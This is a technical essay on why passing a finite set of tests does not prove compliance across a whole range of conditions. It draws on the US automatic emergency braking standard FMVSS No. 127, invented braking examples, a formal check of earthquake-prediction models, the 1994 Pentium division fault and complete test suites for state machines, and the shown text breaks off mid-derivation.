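# Sampled Testing and Formal Certification for Failures Between Test Points in Safety Standards

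## What a safety standard requires and what a test checks

A safety standard is a published rule that a product must satisfy before anyone may lawfully sell or operate it. Many standards cover a range of conditions, such as every speed up to a limit or every temperature between two values. Engineers have two main ways of showing that a product satisfies such a rule. In sampled testing, they run the product under a finite number of conditions and judge each run. In formal certification, they reason mathematically from a description of the product to a conclusion about every condition in the range. The choice matters most where a small change in conditions can sharply change the product's behaviour. The clearest examples are cars that brake or steer under software control and the neural networks inside some of them, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead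 of from rules that a programmer wrote. Aircraft, processors and engines raise the same problem.

Many vehicle standards are performance-based: they state what a system must achieve and leave the design to the maker. The US brake standard for light vehicles, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135, combines this approach with the older one of prescribing the design. It sets stopping distances but also requires a foot pedal. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes these standards, proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that have no driving controls and keeping the stopping distances, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A performance requirement can therefore still apply when the design changes. It also depends more on testing, since an inspector can see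 a pedal but has to measure a stopping distance.

The relevant conditions for an automated system are its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which its maker intends it to work. A test point is one exact combination of conditions, such as 50 km/h on dry asphalt at 20 °C in full daylight, at which engineers run the system and judge the result. To judge it, they need a specification, which is a requirement precise enough that every behaviour either meets it or does not. For example, "the car does not touch the vehicle ahead" is a specification, but "the car brakes in good time" is too vague to be one until someone defines "good time".

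A certificate, in the mathematical sense, is a proof or a computed bound which shows that a specification holds for every input in a declared set. In the car industry, the word refers to a legal act. In the United States the maker itself declares that a vehicle complies, which is called self-certification, while under the UN regulation on automated driving a public authority makes the decision. Calling both of these "approval" avoids confusion with the mathematical sense. Approval affects whether a vehicle can be sold. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report from November 2026, quotes the agency's worry that makers might be unable to self-certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles under a new braking rule. A maker can self-certify without a mathematical proof, and having one would not in itself permit the maker to sell the car.

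### The word "any" in US vehicle law

Section 571.4 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Explanation of usage*, defines the word "any" in vehicle safety standards. When a standard uses it with a range of values, the word generally means "the totality of the items or values", and the agency may choose which of them to test. In the section's first example, a vehicle must meet a requirement when tested at any point between 18 and 22 inches above the ground. The agency may test at just one height, but the vehicle must be capable of meeting the requirement at every height in that range. In a second example, a tyre whose maker lists several rims as suitable must perform on whichever one the agency picks.

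Logical notation makes the mismatch easy to see. Let X be the set of all conditions that the standard covers, and let φ(x) stand for "the vehicle meets the specification at condition x". The law requires

for all x in X: φ(x).

A programme of N tests that all pass establishes

for x₁, x₂, …, x_N: φ(x₁), φ(x₂), …, φ(x_N).

A vehicle that complies everywhere will pass at every tested point. But passing at N points does not imply that the vehicle complies everywhere, unless the standard covers only those points or some further fact about the vehicle establishes compliance at the rest. A single failing run is a counterexample, a concrete input at which the vehicle violates the specification, so it shows that the vehicle does not comply, however many other runs it passes.

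The definition of "any" lets the agency choose the test speeds, which deters makers from gaming the test. A maker who knew that the agency always tests at 50 and 80 km/h could tune a system to those two speeds and neglect the rest. The agency's freedom to choose helps much less with a defect that the maker has never noticed, because the agency has no reason to pick the one speed at which the defect shows.

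### Automatic emergency braking under FMVSS No. 127

FMVSS No. 127 illustrates the definition. It covers automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which a car detects an imminent collision and applies its own brakes if the driver has not. NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024 and estimated in the final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, that it would save at least 362 lives a year. The text in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to cars and light trucks built on or after 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small producers.

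The standard includes an equipment requirement and a set of track tests. Under the equipment requirement, the AEB system must operate at any forward speed above 10 and below 145 km/h when the car approaches a vehicle ahead, and above 10 and below 73 km/h when it approaches a pedestrian. In most of the track tests, the car must stop or slow without touching a dummy vehicle or a mannequin. In the false-activation tests, it must not brake hard without reason.

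| Track test | Speed of the tested car | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | any, 10–80 km/h | daylight |
| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver brakes | any, 70–100 km/h | daylight |
| Vehicle ahead moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | any, 40–80 km/h | daylight |
| Vehicle ahead moving at 20 km/h, driver brakes | any, 70–100 km/h | daylight |
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 50 or 80 km/h | gap of any 12–40 m; deceleration of any 0.3–0.5 g |
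| Adult pedestrian crosses | any, 10–60 km/h | daylight, and darkness in one version |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | any, 10–50 km/h | daylight |
| Pedestrian stands in the road | any, 10–55 km/h | daylight and darkness |
| Pedestrian walks along the road | any, 10–65 km/h | daylight and darkness |
| False activation: steel plate, or gap between two cars | 80 km/h | daylight |

Speed is only one dimension of X. The standard also covers any air temperature from 0 to 40 °C, any track slope up to 1 percent, any battery charge from 5 to 100 percent, and any available cruise control setting. Each test point fixes one value for every dimension, so even a long test programme checks only a small fraction of the combinations in X.

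The standard requires automatic braking at speeds up to 145 km/h, but no track test runs above 100 km/h. A car that failed to brake automatically for a stopped vehicle at 120 km/h would violate the standard, and none of the prescribed tests would detect the failure. Some requirements are themselves limited to fixed speeds. For example, when the vehicle ahead slows down, the no-contact requirement applies only at 50 and 80 km/h, although it covers a continuous range of gaps and decelerations.

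The required range X also excludes conditions that a driver might expect it to cover. The standard counts 2,000 lux or more as daylight and 0.2 lux or less as darkness, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets. It also leaves out rain and fog. A system that failed at dusk would be a safety problem and a reason to rewrite the standard, but the failure would lie outside the required range. The term "failure between test points" covers only violations under untested conditions inside that range.

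Manufacturers asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent", two words in the equipment requirement. In its reply to their petitions, NHTSA (2024) declined, on the grounds that the rule's definition of AEB already explains how a system operates and that "imminent" has its plain meaning. The agency did delete "imminent" from the performance test for vehicles ahead, to make clear that the test does not assess when the brakes come on. That test now checks only for contact, which anyone at the track can observe. The equipment requirement is still less precise, and anyone who wanted to prove mathematically that a system meets it would first have to define "imminent".

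### What the makers and the agency said about ranges

Much of the argument over FMVSS No. 127 concerned the difference between passing some tests and passing every possible test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, asked the agency to lower the maximum test speeds and adjust the range of gaps between cars. It singled out the test in which both cars travel at 80 km/h and the lead car brakes, because a vehicle has to pass that test at any gap between 12 and 40 metres. Manufacturers also wanted five passes in seven runs to count as passing the test, and pointed out that the ordinary brake standard allows several attempts at some of its tests. They also objected that the agency may make unlimited runs on one car, which could wear out its parts.

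NHTSA refused these requests. It replied that the tests do not measure durability and that it would not use them to do so. It rejected the five-in-seven proposal on the grounds that a rule without repeat attempts was practicable and met the need for safety. That proposal would have changed the specification as well as the test, from "the car does not touch the target" to "the car touches the target in at most two runs of seven". φ(x) would then describe a frequency at each setting.

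The makers still had a real concern, because two runs at the same nominal setting can end differently. The Alliance cited NHTSA's own research on three vehicles between 16 and 40 km/h, in which the time left before impact when braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers about 1.7 metres in that time. The Alliance argued that makers would have to design in extra margin for this variation, and that the agency had not accounted for this. NHTSA answered that makers are responsible for controlling variation between cars of the same model, since every vehicle sold has to meet the minimum. It also conceded that there is variability on real roads that a federal standard cannot test efficiently.

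NHTSA also relied on test results to argue that the rule was practicable. In its research on 2023 models, one vehicle avoided contact at each tested speed in each scenario with a vehicle ahead, though not on every run at the most severe setting. NHTSA concluded that "a tested vehicle was able to meet the performance requirements". Strictly, that conclusion extends N results to the whole ranges the requirements cover. The results may still have been enough for the agency's purpose, since showing that a technology is feasible doesn't require knowing what one car does at every speed. A manufacturer has a harder claim to support when it declares that each car it sells complies.

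The rule has changed since, mostly in its dates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned a federal appeals court to review it on 17 January of that year, and according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the case was still on hold after a government status report of March 2026. The agency's minor amendments of November 2024 were first planned to take effect in January 2025 but did so on 20 March, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed to give large makers until 1 September 2031 and small ones until 1 September 2032. Despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the extension is not final. It is open for public comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

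In preliminary tests of 2025 models, which are one reason for the proposal, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, towards the edges of X. The Alliance still calls it unrealistic to require cars to avoid the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The proposal would also clarify the tolerances on test speed. A driver or robot must currently hold the car within 1.6 km/h of the chosen speed, so a test "at 80 km/h" may take place anywhere from 78.4 to 81.6 km/h.

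### A car, an obstacle and 45 metres

A simple invented car will make the problem exact. It drives towards a stationary obstacle and detects it at a distance of 45 metres. For the first t = 0.5 seconds after detection it keeps its speed, while the system reacts. Then it slows at a constant a = 8 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second it covers v·t metres before the brakes bite and v²/(2a) metres while they work, so its margin, the distance by which it meets the requirement, is

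m(v) = 45 − (v·t + v²/(2a)).

The car fails at any speed v where its margin m(v) is negative. At 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) it needs 1.9 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 43.1 metres. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) it needs 42.0 metres, which leaves 3.0. Let the required range be 10 to 80 km/h, as in the FMVSS No. 127 test with a stopped vehicle ahead and no help from the driver. The specification requires m(v) to stay above zero at every speed in that range, and this car meets it.

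Suppose a second version of the car has the same brakes and sensors but a faulty filter in its software. If the car is travelling between 62 and 63 km/h when it detects the obstacle, the filter suppresses braking for the whole approach. The formula then no longer describes the car, which hits the obstacle at over 17 m/s without slowing down. At every other detection speed, the two versions behave identically. For example, a car that detects the obstacle at 70 km/h brakes normally to a stop, even as it slows through 63 and 62 km/h.

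Suppose engineers test both cars at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 km/h. Both pass all eight runs with the same margins to the centimetre, but only one complies. The agency would be allowed to order a run at 62.5 km/h, but it would have no reason to based on the eight results. Even if it did, the run might miss the fault, because the tolerance allows an actual speed anywhere from 60.9 to 64.1 km/h.

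The two cars gave the same eight results, so no analysis of those results alone can tell them apart. Justifying a claim about the whole range therefore also requires knowledge of the car or of how the engineers chose their speeds. Given passes at x₁ to x_N, what further premise would justify concluding that φ(x) holds for all x in X, and what evidence would support that premise?

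## How a failure can lie between passing tests

Engineers who test a few points usually also assume that performance changes gradually between them. The invented car without the faulty filter stops with 19.3 metres to spare at 60 km/h and 3.0 metres at 80 km/h. At 70 km/h its margin is 11.7 metres, so an estimate from the two neighbouring tests would be nearly right. Such estimates can go wrong in four main ways, and an extra test that catches one may miss another.

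### Four forms of failure

The faulty filter creates a narrow band of failure from 62 to 63 km/h. Evenly spaced tests are sure to land in a band only if the spacing is no larger than the band's width. If the band could lie anywhere, tests 10 km/h apart have a 1 in 10 chance of hitting one that is 1 km/h wide. Tests every 0.5 km/h from 10 to 80 km/h would certainly find it, but they would take 141 runs and vary only the speed. Repeating them at every combination of five temperatures, five slopes and five levels of battery charge would take 17,625 runs.

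A worst case in the middle of a range can be much wider and still escape, because testers often save effort by trying only the two ends. Suppose a standard required the car to stop from 80 km/h in any light, including the dusk that FMVSS No. 127 leaves out. The car has a camera that works best by day and an infrared sensor that works best at night. Let s run from 0 in full daylight to 1 in darkness. The camera detects the obstacle at 60 − 50s metres, the infrared sensor at 20 + 40s metres, and the car brakes on whichever signal comes first. It needs 42 metres to stop. In daylight and in darkness it has 60, so it passes both tests with 18 metres to spare. At s = 0.44 neither sensor reaches beyond 38 metres, and the car hits the obstacle. It fails over nearly a fifth of the range, and one test at the halfway point would have shown it. (Fog of middling density can trouble a steering network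 in a similar way, as a later section describes.)

Other failures come from an abrupt change when the system switches modes. An older test protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguished "AEB City" systems, which work mostly at lower speeds, from "AEB Inter-Urban" systems for higher speeds. Suppose a car has one of each and switches between them at 60 km/h. Its low-speed system detects the obstacle at 25 metres and its high-speed system at 45. The car stops with 6.0 metres to spare at 50 km/h, using the low-speed system, and with 19.3 metres to spare at 60 km/h, using the high-speed system. But from just above 59 km/h up to the changeover, it still relies on the low-speed system and needs more than 25 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The tests at 50 and 60 km/h don't reveal this failure, since the car passes both and has a larger margin at 60.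 A tester who knew about the changeover would find the fault by testing at 59.9 km/h.

Some failures occur only when several factors combine. Suppose the original car is travelling at 80 km/h, a nearly empty battery adds 0.07 seconds to its reaction time, freezing air reduces its braking by 0.3 m/s², and a 1 percent downhill slope reduces it by another 0.1 m/s². Any one of these factors alone leaves a margin of at least 1.4 metres, and any two leave at least 0.2 metres. With all three, the car needs 45.2 metres to stop but has only 45. Seven of the eight possible combinations pass, and a programme that varies one factor at a time never tests the one that fails.

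### Braking tests on real cars

If a car's margin always shrank as its speed rose, a pass at the top speed would guarantee a pass at every lower speed. The formula for the invented car has this property, but real braking systems need not, because their software chooses when to start braking. The motoring organisation AAA tested cars against a stationary dummy car at 12, 25 and 35 mph (19, 40 and 56 km/h), with five runs at each speed. In the run-by-run results in AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), the margin of a 2024 Jeep Grand Cherokee grew with speed, from an average of 1.5 metres at 12 mph to 1.9 metres at 25 mph and 2.1 metres at 35 mph. The margin cannot keep growing indefinitely, and at 55 mph no car that AAA tried could avoid the target.

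A car that failed at one speed and passed at a higher one would be stronger evidence. NHTSA reported nearly this result from its 2023 research, in which some vehicles hit the pedestrian mannequin at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds. The agency left the details to a separate report, so readers can't tell from the final rule whether those vehicles always failed at 10 km/h or only sometimes.

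The other candidates are weaker. In darkness, a 2023 Nissan Pathfinder touched a stationary target in one of five runs at 10 km/h and in none of five at 50 km/h. In AAA's tests, a 2017 Jeep Grand Cherokee avoided the target once in five runs at 12 mph, twice at 25 mph and never at 35 mph. Differences of a single run could easily be chance. NHTSA's results for a BMW iX show how much two runs at the same setting can differ. In daylight at 50 km/h, it avoided a stationary target in four of five runs, but in the other it barely braked and hit the target at 49.4 km/h.

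Neither set of results contains a car that clearly passes at one speed, fails repeatedly at a higher speed and passes again at an even higher one. This is weak evidence that no such car exists, because AAA's main comparison used three speeds and NHTSA's published tables for a stationary target cover 10, 50 and 70 km/h. A fault like the invented filter's would have shown up only if it occurred at one of those speeds.

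### A distance rule and 1.6 billion grid points

Running a computer model costs far less than crash-testing cars, so a tester can try far more points. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, compared very large grids of tests with a formal method. The models predict lateral spreading, in which an earthquake softens wet soil and the ground slides sideways towards a free face such as a riverbank. They were trained on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. Each model takes four inputs: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope of the ground, and the peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of shaking in multiples of gravity (g). The main model, built with a method called XGBoost, predicted correctly for 82.5 percent of the sites held back from training.

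Kumar wrote down four rules that a sensible model should obey:

- It should not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- It should not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face when shaking is below 0.35 g. This is the distance rule.
- It should obey the distance rule at least on flat ground, with a slope below 0.1 percent.

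The main model broke all four rules. To see whether ordinary testing would have revealed the violation of the distance rule, Kumar ran the model on five uniform grids, each with the same number of evenly spaced values for every input. The last column of the table follows from spacing the distances evenly from 0 to 3.29 km, the range in the study.

| Values per input | Points in total | Points where the distance rule applies | Running time | First distance past 2.5 km |
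|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 810,000 | 18,900 | under 0.1 s | 2.609 km |
| 50 | 6.25 million | 150,000 | 0.1 s | 2.551 km |
| 100 | 100 million | 2.16 million | 1.7 s | 2.526 km |
| 150 | 506 million | 10.53 million | 17 s | 2.517 km |
| 200 | 1.6 billion | 32.64 million | 184 s | 2.513 km |

None of the grids found a violation. A logic solver, which analyses the model's formulas instead of running the model at chosen inputs, found one in 0.19 seconds. It was at 2.501 km from a free face, with shaking of 0.33 g, a slope of 0.05 percent and groundwater at 1.73 metres. The model's predicted probability of spreading there was 54 percent. The violations lie in a strip from 2.500 to 2.505 km, on ground with a slope below 0.05 percent. This 5-metre strip fits between two neighbouring distances on the finest grid, 2.496 and 2.513 km, which are about 16.5 metres apart.

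The strip results from the model's structure, which adds up the scores of 100 decision trees. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the distance is below 2.505 km, and outputs a fixed score for each set of answers. These conditions divide the input space into boxes. The total score is constant inside a box and can jump at its edge. Training places the edges to fit the data, which included only four sites where the distance rule applies. None of the four had spread, but so few sites did little to constrain the model, and Kumar explains that positive scores accumulate where data are sparse. A box that predicts spreading probably starts below 2.5 km, where the rule allows it, and extends 5 metres too far. The failure is therefore narrow, ends at a jump in the score, and occurs only when several inputs fall within certain ranges at once.

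The comparison is weaker evidence against testing than it seems, because the strip begins exactly where the rule does, at 2.5 km, and testers often try values just past a boundary. A tester who fixed the distance at 2.501 km, the slope at zero and the shaking at 0.33 g, and then varied the groundwater depth, would have had a good chance of finding the violation within a few hundred runs.

The spacing of the grids was also unlucky. With 201 values per input instead of 200, one of the distances would have been 2.5004 km, which is inside the strip. A grid with 51 values per input would also have included that distance, with only 6.8 million points. If Kumar's limits for the strip are right, this smaller grid would probably have found the failure that the grid of 1.6 billion points missed. Random sampling would have done better too, because about 1 in 33,000 points drawn from the region where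 the rule applies would land in the strip, so 32.64 million draws would have put nearly 1,000 there.

The study shows that those particular uniform grids missed failures, not that testing in general would have. It also shows that a large number of passing points is weak evidence by itself. A tester who saw 32.64 million passes and no failures could not have known that one more value per input would have changed the result. Testing values just past a boundary also requires knowing where the boundaries are. The distance rule states its boundaries, but nothing in a braking standard would suggest testing at 62 km/h.

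Sampling easily found wider failures. Kumar checked the shaking rule on 120 sample profiles, increasing the shaking while holding the other inputs fixed, and every unconstrained XGBoost model broke the rule on all 120. The groundwater violations also extended well beyond a thin strip. The main model gave a 91 percent probability of spreading at one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres.

The solver was slow on a second type of model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, where one query about the distance rule took 1,331 seconds (about 22 minutes). The query produced a counterexample at 2.52 km. Kumar reports no grid search on that model for comparison.

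The violations were hard to remove. When Kumar constrained the XGBoost model to follow the expected direction for three inputs, it satisfied the shaking rule but still violated the other three, and its accuracy fell to 69.3 percent. An Explainable Boosting Machine with all four directions fixed had an accuracy of 67.2 percent and satisfied every rule except the one on groundwater, which it violated at a depth of 5.003 metres with a predicted probability of 50.3 percent. None of the 33 models in the study both satisfied all four rules and had accuracy above 80 percent.

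### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 a fault of this kind reached millions of customers. Intel had given its Pentium processor a faster division method, called SRT after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, that resembles long division. At each step the chip uses the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far to look up the next digit of the answer in a built-in table, then subtracts. The table had 2,048 cells, of which 1,066 should have held a value from −2 to +2. Intel lost five of the +2 entries when it converted the table into the pattern for manufacturing, so those cells held 0 in the finished chips.

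A division that reached one of the five cells got a wrong digit, and the error carried into the later steps. In the best-known example, a faulty Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Most errors were smaller, appearing only in the ninth or tenth significant digit, so a wrong answer usually looked reasonable.

Ordinary testing had little chance of finding this error. In the common double-precision format, the Pentium worked with numbers of up to 53 significant binary digits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different pairs, ignoring their scale. The magazine *Byte* estimated that 1 in 9 billion divisions of random numbers would be wrong. A test of a billion random divisions would therefore have had only about a 1 in 10 chance of showing an error, even with every answer checked against a correct one. The failure depended on both the divisor and the numerator.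 Only about 5 in 1,024 divisors could lead to an empty cell, and *Byte*'s estimate implies that such a divisor gave a wrong answer with only about 1 numerator in 44 million.

Someone who knew the design could have found all five gaps quickly by comparing the 1,066 entries in the manufacturing pattern with the intended values.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found the fault by accident while computing with prime numbers. He noticed inconsistent results in June 1994 but did not rule out other causes, such as mistakes in his own program, until October. Intel had reportedly also discovered the fault by June but had not announced it. The company at first offered replacements only to users who could show that the fault affected them. In December it offered to replace every faulty chip on request. The biographical memoir *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February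 1948 – 22 August 2017* (2018) puts the cost of the recall at $475 million.

The estimate of 1 in 9 billion applies only to numbers chosen at random, which isn't how real programs choose them. A program that keeps dividing the same affected pair of numbers gets the wrong answer every time. John Romero, who worked on the video game *Quake*, recalled that his colleague Michael Abrash spent hours finding the exact conditions under which the fault made parts of a game level appear from certain camera angles.

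After the recall, chipmakers turned to proving their circuits correct, a practice called formal verification. While developing the Pentium 4, Intel used it to find several bugs that could have led to a similar recall. All the major manufacturers now analyse their floating-point hardware formally, according to the *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit, Jan 25–26, 2017, Washington, DC* (2017). Formal methods worked well enough on the critical arithmetic units of Intel's Core i7 that Intel largely stopped testing them by simulation.

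Mathematical reasoning done by hand can also contain mistakes. *Correction to the 2005 paper* (2014) corrected an error in a 2005 paper on choosing valid tables for SRT division. It also records a critic's objection to informal arguments in this field. The critic preferred proofs that a computer checks line by line, and his own used more than 800 lemmas, or intermediate results.

Formal verification is still not routine. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) describes the verification of a circuit that only adds floating-point numbers. The engineers had to split the design into stages and prove each one separately, using counterexamples from their tool to make corrections along the way. They found and fixed defects in the circuit before they could prove that it matched its reference model.

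## When a finite set of tests is enough

Chipmakers turned to proof because they could not test every division. More than twenty years before the Pentium fault, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing software can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Even a simple program accepts so many inputs that a tester can try only a negligible share of them, and the untested inputs may include whole classes of critical cases.

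The remark holds for a black box, a system that the tester knows only through the results of its runs, such as the two invented cars with the same eight results. The remark does not hold when the tester also knows something that links the tested conditions to the untested ones. Several kinds of knowledge can do this, and they differ in how much work they save and how they can fail.

### Small sets of inputs

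If a program has few possible inputs, a tester can run them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's remark, points out that his own essay allows for this case. Suppose the filter in the faulty car reads only the speed, which a sensor reports in steps of 0.1 km/h. There are 701 readings from 10 to 80 km/h. A computer can run the filter on all of them in well under a second and will find the readings between 62 and 63 km/h that suppress braking.

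This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. At a billion divisions per second, trying every pair of significant digits in the Pentium's double-precision format, ignoring the scale of the numbers, would take over 600 trillion years. Memory also adds cases to test. If the filter averaged the last 20 readings, there would be about 10⁵⁷ possible sequences. Even testing all 701 readings checks only the filter, so the sensor could still report the wrong speed, or the brakes could be weak.

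### Inputs that the program treats alike

A tester can save work by dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the program handles the same way. If every input in a class leads to the same output, one test is enough for the whole class.

Kumar's main earthquake model shows how much testing this can save. The conditions in its trees form a finite, though possibly very large, number of boxes, and each box is one such class. A tester who read the box edges from the trees and tried one point in each box where the distance rule applies would have been certain to find the violation that 1.6 billion evenly spaced points missed.

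The classes have to come from the program itself. Testers often derive them from the specification instead, by asking which inputs should be treated the same. A tester who worked from a braking standard would put 61 and 62.5 km/h in one class, test 61, and miss the faulty filter.

The outputs also have to be discrete. The decision whether to brake can be the same for a whole class of speeds, but the distance left after stopping changes with every small change in speed.

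### Controllers with memory

Most controllers have memory, so the same input can have different effects at different times. Engineers often describe such a controller as a finite state machine, which is a list of states with an output and a next state for each input. Here is a brake controller with two states and two inputs, "detect" (an obstacle has appeared) and "reset":

| State | On "detect" | On "reset" |
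|---|---|---|
| Idle | brake on, go to Braking | no action, stay in Idle |
| Braking | brake on, stay in Braking | release brake, go to Idle |

A finite-state machine can receive infinitely many input sequences, but the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii each published in the 1970s, needs only finitely many tests. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), an implementation that passes these tests and has no more states than the specification gives the right outputs on every possible sequence.

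The method needs a set P of input sequences that reach each state, and a set W of sequences that tell the states apart by their outputs. In the example, the controller starts in Idle, and "detect" takes it to Braking. "Reset" tells the two states apart, because it releases the brake in only one of them. The test suite, in the form given by *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), is

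T = P · I(k+1) · W,

where I(k+1) contains every input sequence of length k + 1 or less, including the empty one, and k is the number of extra states that the implementation might have. The dots mean that the tester runs the parts one after another. For k = 0, once the tester drops every sequence that is just the beginning of another, three tests remain:

- detect, detect, reset
- detect, reset, reset
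- reset, reset

Suppose a controller with at most two states passes all three tests. "Reset" did nothing at the start but released the brake after "detect", so the controller must have been in two different states, and it has no others. The tests also apply each input in each state and then use "reset" to identify the next state. All four entries in the table are therefore correct. Any longer sequence repeats those four steps in some order, so its outputs are correct too.

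The proof fails if the controller has a hidden third state. Suppose it enters that state on the second "detect" in a row, and a third "detect" then switches the brake off. The controller still passes all three tests, because none of them applies "detect" three times. Allowing for one extra state (k = 1) doubles the suite to six tests, and one of these, "detect, detect, detect, reset", exposes the fault. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite suite is enough, because the controller could have a fault that appears only in a sequence longer than any tested.

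Allowing for extra states soon makes a test suite very long. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), the worst-case length grows with the cube of the number of states in the specification, but each possible extra state multiplies it by the number of inputs.

A safety standard rarely requires a product to match a reference design exactly, and a weaker requirement can take fewer tests to check. In a three-state example in *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021), four tests were enough to prove that an implementation met its requirement. A fifth test, needed only to check for an exact match, showed that the implementation differed from the reference design in one output, which did not affect whether it met the requirement.

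### A train controller with 28 classes of input

The W-method needs a finite list of inputs, but real controllers read continuous quantities such as speed. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) described using equivalence classes to handle such inputs as a research challenge. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, worked through the example of a controller for a driverless freight train. It reads the train's position, speed and other values but gives only three commands: accelerate, coast or brake.

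The conditions in the controller's design divide its inputs into 28 classes. One class contains every case in which the power is on, the track is clear, the destination is far away, the position estimate is reliable and the train is going too fast. Treating each class as a single input gives a machine with six states. The H-method, a relative of the W-method, then produces about 600 tests. Each test has at most four steps, with up to two to reach a state, one to try an input and one to identify the state that follows.

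These tests prove that the controller's logic is correct if its code has no extra states and switches between behaviours under exactly the same conditions as the design. Engineers can check both by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. A fault like the filter's would add a condition that is not in the design, such as "speed between 62 and 63 km/h". All 600 tests might miss the fault, but static analysis would reveal the added condition. If engineers could not inspect the code and had to allow for one extra state, the suite could grow to nearly 17,000 tests, assuming growth in line with the worst-case estimate.

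Eder and colleagues claim this proof only for individual software modules. They advise against complete test suites for a whole system and leave the combination of hardware and software to separate tests. *Model-Based Conformance Testing and Property Testing With Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang, Krafczyk and Peleska, 2022) has since presented a general theory for testing whether machines of this kind match a design exactly or meet individual requirements.

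### Testing only the hardest case

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as a stopping margin, the tester needs a different kind of link. The simplest is monotonicity, which means that the margin only ever moves in one direction as a condition gets harder. The margin of the invented car without the faulty filter changes with speed at the rate

m′(v) = −(t + v/a),

which is negative at every speed in the range. The margin is therefore smallest at 80 km/h, where it is 3.02 metres, and one test at that speed proves that the car complies from 10 to 80 km/h. The test has to reach the full speed. If the driver or robot actually holds 78.4 km/h, as the tolerance allows, the result proves nothing about the last 1.6 km/h.

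The same argument works for several factors at once. The car in the earlier example failed only when a nearly empty battery, freezing air and a downhill slope occurred together. Each factor reduces the car's margin, so the combination of all three is the hardest case. Testing that combination would have revealed the failure, and a pass would have shown that the car could also handle the other seven combinations.

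*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to prove things about a system from measurements, describes a related property of systems that change over time. In a monotone system, a run that starts ahead of another stays ahead. According to the survey, monotonicity can reduce the amount of data needed and sometimes removes the need for stronger assumptions.

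Monotonicity fails when the hardest case lies somewhere unexpected, as it did at dusk for the car with two sensors. Real braking systems may not be monotone in speed either, since some cars hit NHTSA's mannequin at 10 km/h but not at much higher speeds.

### Critical cases for four autopilots

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues applied a version of the hardest-case argument to the open-source autopilots Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL. They divided driving into following a road, merging with traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. In each situation, the car approaches a place where it may have to give way, then either waits or goes. Two other vehicles matter most, one whose route may cut across the car's path and one on the road beyond.

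From the car's braking and acceleration, Li and colleagues calculated the tightest positions and speeds at which a safe choice still exists. At a junction, for example, the other vehicle might be just far enough away for the car to cross. An autopilot that handles this case should also handle the other vehicle being farther away, so the tester can skip the easier cases. Since the car always has a safe option, a crash points to a defect in the autopilot rather than an impossible scenario.

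The tests revealed major defects in all four autopilots, including accidents, software failures and violations of traffic rules. Most of the accidents happened as the car switched from approaching cautiously to crossing, because the autopilot overestimated what the vehicle could do. In other cases the car was safe but so cautious that it could cause congestion. Many of the defects depended on finely tuned positions and speeds that would have been hard to find with random simulation.

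These failures are counterexamples, so they are valid without any further assumption. A pass would be harder to interpret, because inferring from the tightest case that the autopilot would also pass the easier ones assumes that it behaves as any well-designed autopilot would. Li and colleagues found control policies that depart from common-sense engineering, and an autopilot with such a policy might pass the tightest case and still fail an easier one. The study claims only that testing can detect violations and estimate the probability that a property holds.

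### A limit on how fast the margin can change

A tester who doesn't know which case is hardest can use a limit on how fast the margin changes. This limit is the Lipschitz constant, L. For any two conditions x and y in the range, it guarantees that

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

Suppose every point in the range lies within a distance r of some test. Pick any untested point x and let xᵢ be the nearest test. The margin at x can be lower than the margin at xᵢ by at most L·r, so

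m(x) ≥ m(xᵢ) − L·r.

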